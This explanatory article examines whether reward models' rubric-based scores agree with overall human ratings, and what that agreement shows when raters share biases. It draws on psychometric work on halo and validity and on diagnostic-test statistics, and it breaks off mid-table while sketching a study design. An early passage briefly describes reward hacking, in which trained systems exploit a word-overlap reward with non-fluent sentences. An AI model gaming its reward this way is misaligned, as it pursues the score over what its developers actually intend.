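# Do Reward Model Scores Agree with Overall Human Ratings, and What Does the Agreement Show When Raters Share Biases?

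## Criterion scores and overall ratings: what is being compared

A reward model gives each answer a numerical score, and developers train another model to produce answers that score higher. Reward models supply much of the training signal for chatbots, because nobody can write an automatic test for tact as they can for arithmetic. Many reward models use a scoring rule, which consists of a list of criteria, such as correctness and clarity, and the weights or formula that combine the scores on those criteria into one number. Developers often check that number against overall ratings, in which a person judges an answer's quality as a whole, without a formula.

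### From human ratings to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic process in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow a user's request. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better, and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, they train the language model with reinforcement learning, scoring its new answers with the reward model and adjusting the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

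The usual reward model is itself a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and its answer. It learns through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons in which the chance that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the gap between their scores, r₁ and r₂:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. This penalty is 0.31 if the preferred answer scored one point higher and 1.31 if it scored one point lower. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 4 from such a model has no meaning by itself.

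A reward only approximates what developers want, and models are trained to maximize the reward even where the two differ. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) notes that earlier systems were rewarded for sharing words with a reference text, and that some learned to earn this reward with sentences that weren't fluent, which researchers call reward hacking. Rewards that track meaning or human preference are harder to exploit this way, but a reward model can still learn to rely on the wrong features of an answer, such as its length.

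### Where the scoring rule comes in

A preference between two answers doesn't specify any criteria, so developers have to add them. One way is to ask people to rate each answer on several qualities and train the reward model to predict each rating. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for generated video, points out that raters add noise to the data when they must choose between neighbouring points on a scale for borderline cases. VisionReward, an earlier system the paper discusses, instead uses yes-or-no questions and learns a weight for each question from people's preferences between pairs.

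The scores on separate criteria are then weighted and combined. According to Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, the weights can come from the designers of the criteria, from preference data, from correlations among the criteria, or from adjustments during training. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses preference data to fit the weights so that the preferred answer in each pair outscores the rejected one by a wide margin. Such weights will match overall preferences on those answers partly because they were fitted to them, which is a reason to test the weights on new answers.

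In a third arrangement, a language model rates answers in place of a person. This model judge checks each answer against a written list of criteria, called a rubric, and the weighted sum of its verdicts is the reward. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibit. Its hard rules include naming exactly five artifacts, and it lists engaging language lower down as a "principle".

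Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the standard formula. If cⱼ is 1 when the answer meets criterion j and 0 when it does not, and wⱼ is that criterion's weight, then

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between a prompt with seven criteria and a prompt with twenty. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write the criteria for each prompt and label them by importance. They set the weights by hand: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.8 for avoiding a common pitfall. The formula also works with graded scores instead of ones and zeros.

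The same paper describes a variant called implicit aggregation, in which the model judge reads the whole list of criteria and then gives a single mark from 1 to 10. No formula calculates that mark from criterion scores, so it is an overall rating by a model that has read the criteria.

Some rules combine scores by multiplying them. *FACES* (2026), which trains a system for emotional-support conversations, averages three scores for how well the system reads the person's situation, then multiplies that average by a score for strategy and a score for outcome. An answer in an invalid format gets zero. Because the factors are multiplied, a high score on one can't make up for a zero on another, as it could in a sum.

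### A small example

Suppose someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache. A developer writes five criteria and gives them the weights from *Rubrics as Rewards*. The two answers and the ratings at the bottom of the table are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
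| Suggests a safer painkiller | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains how the drugs work | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Reads easily | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted sum (out of 3.0) | | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Reward by the rule | | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Overall rating by a pharmacist (1 to 5) | | 2 | 4 |

Answer A scores higher under the rule. It is pleasant and thorough, and recommends paracetamol because it is gentler on the stomach, but never mentions bleeding. The pharmacist rates B well ahead because it contains the one fact the patient needs. With these verdicts, changing the first criterion's weight would produce the pharmacist's order only if the new weight were above 1.3. Multiplying the whole score by the first criterion would also produce that order, since A would then score zero.

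A different rater, who has never heard of the interaction, may well prefer A, which is better written and seems more complete. The overall rating then agrees with the rule, and both rank the answer without the warning higher.

### Why developers use criteria, and why they still check

The simplest reason to use criteria is that they show what a score is based on. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a verdict that one answer beats another "collapses all evaluation criteria into a single comparison", so it doesn't show what was right or wrong with either. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) writes the overall gap between two answers as αΔ + Z, where Δ is their gap on accuracy, α is the share of the overall judgement that accuracy makes up, and Z is the combined effect of everything else. Whoever trains on the verdict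 never sees the two parts separately. If accuracy makes up a fifth of the judgement, a one-point lead in accuracy moves the total by only 0.2, which a nicer layout could cancel.

Criteria also give developers weights to adjust. If a model starts padding its answers, they can raise the weight on brevity without collecting a new set of preferences. Criteria also direct raters' attention, since a rater who has to decide whether an answer gives the correct dose must at least look for the dose. Gunjal and colleagues object to reward models built on plain preferences partly because these tend to rely on length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) makes a similar recommendation on philosophical grounds, arguing that annotators' judgements can play different roles in shaping a model, so developers should split annotation into separable dimensions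 and treat each according to the role that suits it.

The list of criteria may still be wrong. It may lack a criterion that matters, which no weighting can fix. It may count one quality several times under different names, or treat linked criteria as if they were separate. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) criticises flat weighted sums for this last fault, because they treat the list as an unordered checklist and ignore dependencies among its items. In the warfarin example, an explanation of how the drugs work is of little use to a patient who never learns that they interact, but it still receives its 0.3.

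Weights can also cause less obvious problems. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, note that different patterns of verdicts can produce the same total. In the table above, an answer that only warns about bleeding would score 1.0 out of 3.0, and so would a readable answer that only names another painkiller. Fan and colleagues add that when a judge gives graded scores, equally weighted criteria may not affect the total equally. If the judge's scores on one criterion average 0.9 for answers that meet it and 0.1 for answers that fail it, while scores on a second, equally weighted criterion average 0.6 and 0.4, then meeting the first raises the total four times as much, on average, as meeting the second. Rescaling the scores would even this out but magnify the random error in the criterion where the judge least clearly separates passing from failing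 answers.

Overall ratings seem like a natural but imperfect check on all these faults. Raters can respond to things that nobody thought to put on the list, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotators' responses express no real preference. It also argues that the field should establish what such responses measure before refining ways to combine them.

### Three comparisons that often run together

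"The reward agrees with human judgement" can describe three different checks.

The first comparison is between the rule and the overall rating. People (or a model judge) score answers on the criteria, the formula combines the scores, and a researcher compares the result with overall ratings of the same answers. This tests the list of criteria and their weights, and it doesn't require a trained reward model. The warfarin table is a small example of this comparison.

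The second comparison, between the trained model and the rule, tests only whether the model has learned to reproduce the rule's scores. Xie and colleagues ran this kind of check on small language models. They used GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI, to label 4,168 answers to 1,042 questions, with six criteria for each answer. They then measured how closely the small models matched those labels on 521 of the questions, which they had held out from training. They describe the labels as a working target, not human ground truth, so a small model could match every label and still inherit every flaw in the list.

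The third comparison is between the trained model and the overall rating, without the rule as a separate step. A model judge that assigns the reward directly can take the place of the trained model. *FACES* is a fairly clear example: three annotators rated 150 candidate answers from 1 to 5 on five dimensions and on "Overall Quality", and the paper compares the final reward with the average Overall Quality rating. *CogEvol* (2026), a project on generating interactive teaching pages, used ratings of 128 pages on a single scale from 0 to 5, given by raters who did not see the reward. A poor result in this comparison has at least two possible causes. The rule may be bad, or the model may apply a good rule badly.

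A measure called "overall" may not be an overall rating in the sense used here. *EgoForge* (2026), which generates first-person video, compares its total reward with an "overall mean" of human ratings. If that mean averages the separate dimensions, as the name suggests, it is a scoring rule with equal weights, and the comparison contains no overall rating.

Even if the model agrees well with the rule, and the rule with the raters, the model may not agree well with the raters. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1. It is 1 when two sets of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. If the model's scores correlate at 0.7 with the rule's, and the rule's correlate at 0.7 with overall ratings, the correlation between the model's scores and the ratings can be anything from just below zero to 1. If both correlations are 0.9, the third must be at least 0.62.

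### Reliability, validity and halo

Two terms from psychology, reliability and validity, help explain what agreement between ratings shows. Reliability is the share of variation in a score that would recur if other raters from the same pool repeated the rating. Validity is the extent to which the score measures what it is supposed to measure. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) placed the two on a continuum. Agreement between two measurements of the same thing is evidence of reliability when the methods are very similar, and of validity when they are very different.

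A score can be reliable and still wrong, because raters can share a bias. If only one rater dislikes bullet points, the bias is rater-specific, and a second rater's scores will tend to expose it. A bias is pool-wide if nearly every rater has it, such as a tendency to trust confident prose. New raters from the same pool will repeat the error, and their agreement will count towards reliability. Detecting a pool-wide bias requires an outside standard, such as a checked fact or a test result.

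Convergent validity is evidence that two measures meant to capture the same thing agree. Developers hope to show this when they compare a rule with overall ratings. Discriminant validity is evidence that measures meant to capture different things can be told apart. Campbell and Fiske required both, because a test can fail by correlating too highly with something it was supposed to differ from. If scores for correctness rise and fall exactly with scores for clarity, we have little reason to believe that raters judged correctness at all.

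That worry goes back to Thorndike (1920), in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*. In a 1915 study of employees at two large industrial corporations, he had found that ratings of the same man for intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability were very highly and very evenly correlated. He concluded that the raters were probably thinking of each man as rather good or rather inferior in general and letting that impression affect their separate judgements. This effect of a rater's general impression on separate criterion scores is called halo. Thorndike inferred it largely from correlations that seemed too high to be believable. Because the traits might really go together, Campbell and Fiske wanted stronger proof and asked for several traits to be measured by several methods.

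In the extreme case of halo, a rater's five criterion scores are all copies of one general impression. The formula divides by the total weight, so the weighted average equals that impression. The rule would then agree perfectly with that rater's overall rating, whatever weights the developer chose.

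## What a correlation between the two scores contains

Few raters are that extreme. A rating usually combines some perception of an answer's quality with some error, and part of that error may appear in both the criterion scores and the overall rating. How much of a correlation comes from quality depends on the size of each part and on who gave the two scores. A simple model with invented numbers shows this exactly.

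### The four parts of a rating

Suppose that each rating of an answer is a sum:

rating = quality + pool-wide bias + rater-specific bias + noise

The rating is meant to measure quality. Pool-wide bias and an individual rater's bias both recur when the same rater scores the answer again, but only pool-wide bias also recurs with other raters. Noise is different every time. Only errors that vary from answer to answer affect a correlation. A rater who gives every answer an extra point doesn't change it, because the differences between answers stay the same.

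Assume that the four parts are unrelated, with variances of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) The variances add up to 1, so the correlation between the scoring rule's total and an overall rating is the total variance of the parts they share.

| Source of the two scores | Shared parts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The same rater | Quality, pool-wide bias, rater-specific bias | 0.80 |
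| Two raters from one pool | Quality, pool-wide bias | 0.60 |
| A rater and an outside standard | Quality | 0.40 |

The outside standard in the last row also has a variance of 1, of which 0.4 comes from quality and 0.6 from things unrelated to the raters, such as luck in a test.

A researcher can measure rater-specific bias, the drop from 0.80 to 0.60, by splitting the raters, but measuring pool-wide bias, the drop from 0.60 to 0.40, requires the outside standard. From the pool's ratings alone, a researcher learns only that quality and pool-wide bias add up to 0.60. The two could be 0.40 and 0.20, 0.60 and 0, or 0.10 and 0.50. How well raters agree with themselves and with each other would be the same in all three cases, but their ratings would correlate with the outside standard at 0.40, 0.60 and 0.10 respectively.

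### What happens with more raters

Averaging several raters is the usual remedy for unreliable ratings. If n raters score an answer, their separate biases and noise partly cancel, and the variance of the average is 0.6 + 0.4/n. Suppose one group of n raters fills in the criteria and a different group of n gives overall ratings. Then

correlation between the two averages = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4/n)

correlation of either average with the outside standard = 0.4 / √(0.6 + 0.4/n)

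| Raters in each group | Agreement between the groups | Correlation with the outside standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.52 |

The extra raters help, since an average of ten is a better guide to quality than one person's view. But agreement rises much faster than accuracy, and it rises to 1 regardless of the pool-wide bias. The limit of 0.52 is also partly due to the outside standard, which mostly reflects things other than quality. With no pool-wide bias and quality still at 0.4, the limit would be 0.63.

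According to *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes*, repeating even a weak medical test eventually gives an accurate diagnosis if the results are independent given the patient's true condition. Raters who share a bias aren't independent in this way. Even when the true quality of a confident but mistaken answer is known, one rater's high score makes the next rater's high score more likely.

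### If the assumptions fail

The numbers change when the assumptions do, and some of the changes are large.

A rater may not carry the same bias into both tasks. Someone who dislikes bullet points might mark an answer down overall but score its correctness fairly. If a rater's bias in one task correlates only 0.5 with their bias in the other, the same-rater correlation falls from 0.80 to 0.70. But a rater who gives both scores in one sitting may carry over a passing mood or want to look consistent. If half the noise carries over, the correlation rises from 0.80 to 0.90, and the gap between same-rater and different-rater agreement then includes some of that noise as well as lasting bias.

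Quality and pool-wide bias may also be correlated, for example because confident answers are often correct. If that correlation is 0.5, agreement between raters rises to 0.69 and the correlation with the outside standard rises to 0.48. If it is −0.5, as it might be in a set of answers chosen because they sound good and are wrong, the figures fall to 0.44 and 0.31. The same raters can therefore seem trustworthy on one set of answers and poor on another.

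A bias may be shared by only part of the rater pool. If the pool consisted of two equally large camps, each with its own shared bias of variance 0.2, the scores of two raters from the same camp would correlate at 0.60 and those of two raters from opposite camps at 0.40. Pairs drawn at random would average about 0.50. A researcher who knew which camp each rater belonged to could expose the bias by comparing the camps, but splitting the raters at random would produce two mixed groups that agreed well with each other.

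An expert's ratings can share the raters' biases, so they are not automatically an outside standard. If confident prose misleads the expert as much as it misleads the raters, the correlation is 0.60, the same as it would be with another rater.

When a scoring rule combines several criterion scores, some of their noise cancels out. Suppose one rater scores five equally weighted criteria, and each score reflects the same quality and biases but has its own independent noise. The total correlates 0.87 with the same rater's overall rating, 0.65 with another rater's and 0.44 with the outside standard. A longer list of criteria can therefore improve agreement by averaging out noise, much as asking one person the same question five times would.

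### The ceiling set by reliability

Noisy scores can't correlate very highly, even when they measure the same thing. The attenuation formula, which Charles Spearman introduced in 1904, gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second)

The true correlation here is the one between the repeatable parts of the two scores. It can't exceed 1, so if the errors in the two scores are independent, the observed correlation can't exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In the model, a single rating has a reliability of 0.6, which is the share of it that would recur with other raters from the pool. The ceiling is therefore √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.60 for two single ratings, and √(0.6 × 0.94) = 0.75 for a single rating compared with an average of ten raters, whose reliability is 0.94.

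Researchers often divide a correlation by its ceiling to correct for unreliability. In the model, this raises the different-rater correlation from 0.60 to 1.00. The corrected value correctly shows that the repeatable parts of the two scores are identical, but a third of the repeatable part is bias. Correction estimates the correlation that an unlimited number of raters would give, and like adding raters, it doesn't remove the bias they share. If the outside standard is perfectly repeatable, its corrected correlation with the ratings is 0.40/√0.6, or 0.52, the limit in the table above.

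When both scores come from the same rater, they correlate at 0.80, above the ceiling of 0.60, and the "corrected" correlation would be 1.33, which is impossible. The correction formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are uncorrelated, but here one rater's errors appear in both. When a study finds a same-rater correlation above the ceiling calculated from different raters, shared error within raters is the first explanation to suspect.

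### Treating each rater as a method

Campbell and Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations among several qualities ("traits"), each measured in several ways ("methods"). They noted that each rater can count as a method. In a hypothetical example, two raters score answers on correctness and clarity. Each criterion score contains 0.4 of the quality it names plus the same biases and noise as before, and real correctness and real clarity correlate weakly, at 0.25.

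| | Rater 1, correctness | Rater 1, clarity | Rater 2, correctness | Rater 2, clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, correctness | (0.80) | | | |
| Rater 1, clarity | 0.50 | (0.80) | | |
| Rater 2, correctness | 0.60 | 0.30 | (0.80) | |
| Rater 2, clarity | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | (0.80) |

The figures in brackets are the correlations we would get if a rater scored the same criterion twice. Campbell and Fiske set four requirements for the other correlations. First, different raters' scores on the same criterion should correlate clearly above zero, which is the evidence of convergent validity. Second, these correlations should be higher than those between different raters' scores on different criteria (here 0.60 against 0.30). Third, they should preferably also be higher than those between one rater's scores on different criteria (0.60 against 0.50). Fourth, the criteria should be related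 in the same pattern whoever rates them, which can be checked only with at least three criteria.

These invented ratings do well, but the matrix also shows a halo effect. Correctness and clarity correlate at 0.50 within a rater and only 0.30 across raters, and the 0.20 difference is rater-specific bias. Bias shared by all the raters is harder to see because it adds 0.20 to every figure in the table. Only 0.10 of the 0.30 correlation across raters comes from the real link between correctness and clarity.

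A different kind of bias shared by the whole pool would make the table more misleading. Suppose the raters all mistake confidence for correctness and short sentences for clarity, and these two biases are unrelated. Agreement on each criterion stays at 0.60, while the 0.50 falls to 0.30 and the 0.30 falls to 0.10. The table now seems to show more clearly that raters can tell the criteria apart, though no rating has become more accurate.

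One example Campbell and Fiske give of this difficulty is a set of tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge, with some items in words and some in pictures. An earlier analysis had attributed 61% of the systematic variance to a general factor common to all the tests. That factor could be real competence, perhaps from experience in a workshop, or it could come from the testing itself, such as the multiple-choice format or the test-takers' motivation. They called the factor uninterpretable without methods that differed more and traits that were more independent.

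Real ratings often fail even the requirements that pool-wide bias can't spoil. Campbell and Fiske found that in a large 1937 study of halo, different raters' scores on the same trait generally agreed less than a single rater's scores on different traits. They also reprinted figures from a 1956 study in which 166 people had peer ratings and objective measures of both intelligence and effort. The peer ratings of the two traits correlated at 0.66, the objective measures at only 0.10. Rated intelligence correlated at 0.46 with both measured intelligence and measured effort. A researcher who had looked only at the correlation with measured intelligence would have thought the ratings reasonably valid.

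Their best example was an assessment of 124 trainee clinical psychologists on 22 traits. For assertiveness, staff ratings correlated with teammates' ratings at 0.71, while self-ratings correlated with teammates' ratings at 0.46. Some of the difference may be because the staff had seen the teammates' ratings before giving their own. Even though assertiveness was one of the most successful traits, self-ratings of assertiveness correlated slightly better with teammates' ratings of talkativeness, at 0.48, than with their ratings of assertiveness.

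Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, list three weaknesses in the original matrix: its correlations mix measurement error with real differences, it has no formal significance tests, and it doesn't clearly separate trait from method. The best-known statistical replacement estimates a separate factor for each trait and each method, but it often fails to produce a usable solution, even on simulated data built to fit it. Marsh and colleagues instead measure each combination of trait and method with several questions, remove the measurement error, and test each requirement on the corrected correlations.

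They also treat traits and methods as equally meaningful, which matters for rating chatbots. If a rater dislikes bullet points, that dislike is a nuisance to a developer who wants to know whether answers are correct. But a developer who wants to please that rater is trying to measure such preferences, and removing them as "method variance" would defeat the purpose. Statistical corrections for measurement error don't settle whether the dislike should count as error or as a preference.

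### Medical tests that make the same mistakes

Doctors face a similar problem when a disease has no perfect test. Statisticians use latent class models to estimate the error rates of several imperfect tests from how the tests' results agree. The simplest versions assume that, given the patient's true condition, the tests make mistakes independently.

Suppose two raters check 100 answers that each contain a factual mistake, and each rater overlooks the mistake in 30 of them. If their oversights are independent, both miss the mistake in about 9 answers and both catch it in about 49, so they agree on about 58. If they overlook the same 30, they agree on all 100, although each still judges only 70 correctly.

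The general formula appears in *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test*. Among people who have the disease, the chance that two tests both detect it is

sensitivity₁ × sensitivity₂ + covariance

where sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test detects, and the covariance measures how far the tests' results go together beyond what their sensitivities explain. For the two raters the covariance is zero in the first case and 0.70 − 0.49 = 0.21 in the second, the largest possible value. An analyst who assumes that it is zero will credit the extra agreement to accuracy.

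In 1985, Vacek studied two tests applied to two populations and showed that dependent errors can make the estimated error rates too low, as Torrance (1994) reports in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*. Torrance extended the work by simulating three or four observers. Observers whose errors were correlated generally appeared more accurate than they were, while an independent observer in the group appeared less accurate. By analogy, if two raters are swayed by confident prose and a third checks the facts, the third may appear to be the least accurate.

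With three observers and yes-or-no verdicts, Torrance's model had seven quantities to estimate and only seven independent pieces of data, so the data could not test the assumption of independence. Classical methods need results from at least four different tests to estimate the dependence as well, according to *Bayesian approaches to modeling the conditional dependence between multiple diagnostic tests* (2001). That is more hopeful than the result for ratings, but these models rely partly on assuming that every patient is either ill or well and that the dependence takes a particular form. When quality is continuous and every rater shares the same bias, a fourth rater adds another correlation of 0.60 but no information for separating the part due to quality from the part due to bias.

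Statisticians disagree about how much this matters in medicine. Torrance-Rynard and Walter (1997) found that assuming independence often causes relatively little bias, though the bias may be serious when a disease is rare and the tests give many false alarms. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) also found generally small bias, even when an outside factor moderately affected both tests. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated sets of 500 patients and five tests and found that wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates. They recommended allowing for dependence even where researchers expect very little, because doing so reduces precision only slightly.

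Keddie and colleagues also treated one imperfect test as if it were perfect. The test missed about a third of true cases, and the specificity of the other tests (the share of healthy people they correctly clear) came out at least 10% too low. Whenever another test detected a case that this test had missed, the analysis counted it as a false alarm. Developers do something similar when they treat overall ratings as the truth. If a scoring rule penalises an answer for a missing warning and the raters didn't notice the omission, the developers count the penalty as an error.

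### Do good qualities go together, or do raters blur them?

A high correlation between criteria may reflect the answers themselves rather than rater bias. Someone who understands a subject tends to write answers that are correct, clear and complete, and a test set with answers from one strong model and one weak one will contain many that are good or bad on every criterion. Cooper's 1981 review *Ubiquitous Halo* separated this real association, called true halo, from illusory halo, the extra correlation that raters introduce.

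When one rater's scores for two qualities correlate, the scores alone don't show whether the qualities really occur together or the rater's general impression influenced both scores. Campbell and Fiske note that Thorndike thought a correlation of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices was unreasonably high. Few people have as firm a sense of how strongly clarity and correctness should correlate in answers about tax law.

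Researchers have shown raters performances in which the true correlations between qualities were already known. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* (1988), people watched sets of videotapes that varied widely in these true correlations, called true halo, and rated them either at once or after a delay. True halo had little influence on the correlations in the ratings, which changed reliably only when the sets differed extremely. Raters exaggerated the correlations only when the true ones were small. On this evidence, correlated ratings are a poor sign that the qualities themselves are correlated.

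Other results make it just as hard to detect halo error from the ratings. *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error* (Solomonson and Lance, 1997) found no relation between the two, which fits the idea that the error comes from a rater's general impression. Several studies had even found "negative" halo, with ratings less correlated than the qualities they described. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* explains this as ordinary halo hidden by inaccurate rating. For example, suppose two qualities truly correlate at 0.70, and the variance in each score is 0.4 quality, 0.2 halo shared by both scores, and 0.4 noise. The scores then correlate at 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.2 = 0.48, which is well below 0.70 even though halo contributes 0.2 of it.

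Balzer and Sulsky (1992), in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, complained that researchers disagreed about what halo was. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) called every major element of the traditional view wrong or problematic, including the beliefs that halo is common and harmful. Because researchers couldn't separate true from illusory halo, the article proposed a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied work. *Rating Delay and Rating Outcomes in Laboratory-based Performance Evaluations* had already concluded from experiments that measures of rater "error" do not always indicate inaccurate ratings.

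Correlation among the criteria in a scoring rule does not prove anything on its own. But whichever kind of halo produced it, when all the criteria rise and fall together, almost any set of positive weights gives nearly the same ranking. Good agreement with overall ratings is then very weak evidence for the weights the developer chose.

### The dispute over shared methods

Organisational psychologists have a similar argument about questionnaires. If employees report both their job satisfaction and their commitment to the firm, the two answers may correlate because the same person gave both. Common-method variance is the variance that several measures share because of how they were taken. For years, reviewers routinely objected to studies based on a single questionnaire on these grounds.

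Spector (2006), in *Method Variance in Organizational Research*, argued that the objection that a shared method inflates correlations had become something of an urban legend. If a shared method were enough to make variables correlate, all the variables in a questionnaire should correlate, and many don't. Conway and Lance (2010), in *What Reviewers Should Expect from Authors Regarding Common Method Bias in Organizational Research*, added that measurement error lowers correlations while a shared method raises them, so an observed correlation isn't necessarily too high. For example, if two qualities truly correlate at 0.50, and the variance of each score is 40% quality, 30% shared method and 30% noise, the observed correlation is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.3, which is also 0.50.

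Podsakoff, MacKenzie and Podsakoff replied in *Sources of Method Bias in Social Science Research* (2012) that shared methods still account for a substantial amount of variance in many measures. A shared method can raise a correlation, lower it or leave it unchanged, so researchers can't assume that the errors will cancel. Podsakoff and colleagues also noted that a shared method can make a single measure seem more reliable and valid than it is.

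The second kind of harm matters most for the check on scoring rules, because a developer who compares a rule with overall ratings usually wants to know whether the rule measures quality, not how strongly two different qualities are related. Spector's argument is a good reason to doubt that every same-rater correlation is inflated, and the size of the bias varies by task and has to be measured. But a correlation can be partly bias without being inflated. In the model, half of the same-rater correlation of 0.80 is bias, yet it isn't inflated in Conway and Lance's sense because it is below the true figure of 1 for the quality in the two scores.

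### Telling preferences from mistakes

Even using the word "bias" requires an assumption that ratings can't establish. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who tries to infer a person's values from their behaviour. It splits the person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, irrationality and error. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

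Any behaviour fits any reward function, because we can always choose a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the person wants. Most of the paper explains why preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this problem. It measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an explanation, and shows that three absurd explanations are among the simplest available. They are that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way, that the person wants to do exactly what he or she does, and that the person wants the opposite of everything he or she does and fails every time.

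The last idea also works on sensible explanations. Any plausible account of someone's wants and biases can be changed by reversing all the wants and making the planner pursue the opposite of whatever it is given. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and the new account is only slightly longer. More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the person's behaviour perfectly.

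Their claim that the true explanation is more complex than the absurd ones is less secure. They call it a conjecture and support it with mostly qualitative arguments. One is that a full account of human bias would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, for example why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. The proofs about simplicity also depend on choosing a "reasonable" programming language, a term with no agreed definition.

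Rating an answer is a kind of behaviour, so the argument applies to ratings. Suppose that raters consistently give higher marks to confident answers. The extra marks are pool-wide bias if the raters want correct answers and mistake confidence for correctness, but they are part of quality if the raters simply like confidence. The ratings would be identical in both cases, so collecting more of them would not show which explanation is right. The division between the 0.4 and the 0.2 in the model is therefore partly a decision about what should count as quality.

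To get further, the observer needs beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and they can't be learned from observation alone. They hope that a few modest assumptions will be enough to infer the rest from data. People already make some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. But that agreement could itself be a shared prejudice, so asking raters which of their own habits are biases isn't a complete solution.

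Checking the facts in an answer can show that the raters gave high marks to false statements. To conclude that the raters made a mistake, a developer must also assume that they wanted the truth. Hardly anyone would dispute that assumption for a question about drug interactions, but it is much stranger for a bedtime story.

### Why low agreement may not be the rule's fault

Shared error can raise agreement, so a score with less of that error can agree less. In the model, a scoring rule that measures quality perfectly correlates only 0.63 with a single rater's overall rating, because quality accounts for just 0.4 of that rating's variance. A rule filled in by the same rater, with all the rater's biases, correlates at 0.80. With more raters, the perfect rule's correlation with their average overall rating approaches 0.82, while the correlation between the biased rule's average score and that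 rating approaches 1.

A smaller improvement also lowers agreement. Suppose a developer replaces vague criteria with questions about checkable facts, which removes the pool-wide bias from the rule and changes nothing else. The rule's correlation with the outside standard rises from 0.40 to 0.45, but its agreement with a different rater's overall rating falls from 0.60 to 0.45, so a team that looked only at agreement would go back to the old criteria.

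The choice of answers can lower agreement too. Campbell and Fiske warned that correlations shrink when the things being rated differ too little. If all the answers come from one good model, the variance in quality might be 0.1 instead of 0.4. The correlation between two raters who are as biased and noisy as before would then be 0.43 instead of 0.60.

Campbell and Fiske thought that two measures of the same trait often disagree, and suggested looking into three explanations. Both measures may be inadequate. One may be sound while the other measures something else, in which case it helps to check what else the other correlates with. Or there may be no single trait to measure. The third explanation could easily apply to overall quality, if a good answer to a frightened patient and a good answer to a pharmacist have little in common beyond being correct. The rule and the raters could then disagree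 because they give different weights to qualities that don't form a single scale.

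## How to design a study that tests the agreement

In the variance model, the scoring rule's total and an overall rating correlate at 0.80 when one person supplies both, and at 0.60 when two people from the same pool each supply one. Each measure correlates with the outside standard at 0.40. A real study has to estimate these correlations, and it can do so by giving different raters different tasks. Suppose researchers collect 200 chatbot answers, four to each of 50 prompts, and randomly assign 60 raters from one pool to groups A, B and C. Group D supplies the outside standard.

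| Group | Task |
|---|---|
| A (20 raters) | Score answers on the criteria only |
| B (20 raters) | Give overall ratings only, without seeing the criteria |
| C (20 raters) | Do both, in random order |
| D | Check a random subset of the answers against an outside standard |

In each of groups A, B and C, every answer gets scores from two raters, so each rater scores all four answers to five of the prompts, or 20 answers in total. Group D might be fact-checkers who compare single claims with reference works. If they see each claim without the rest of the answer, the answer's confident prose can't sway them.

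### What each pair of groups estimates

| Scores compared | What the correlation estimates | Value in the model | Approximate 95% interval, 200 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule and overall rating, same rater in C | Same-rater agreement | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.84 |
| Rule from A, overall rating from B | Different-rater agreement | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.68 |
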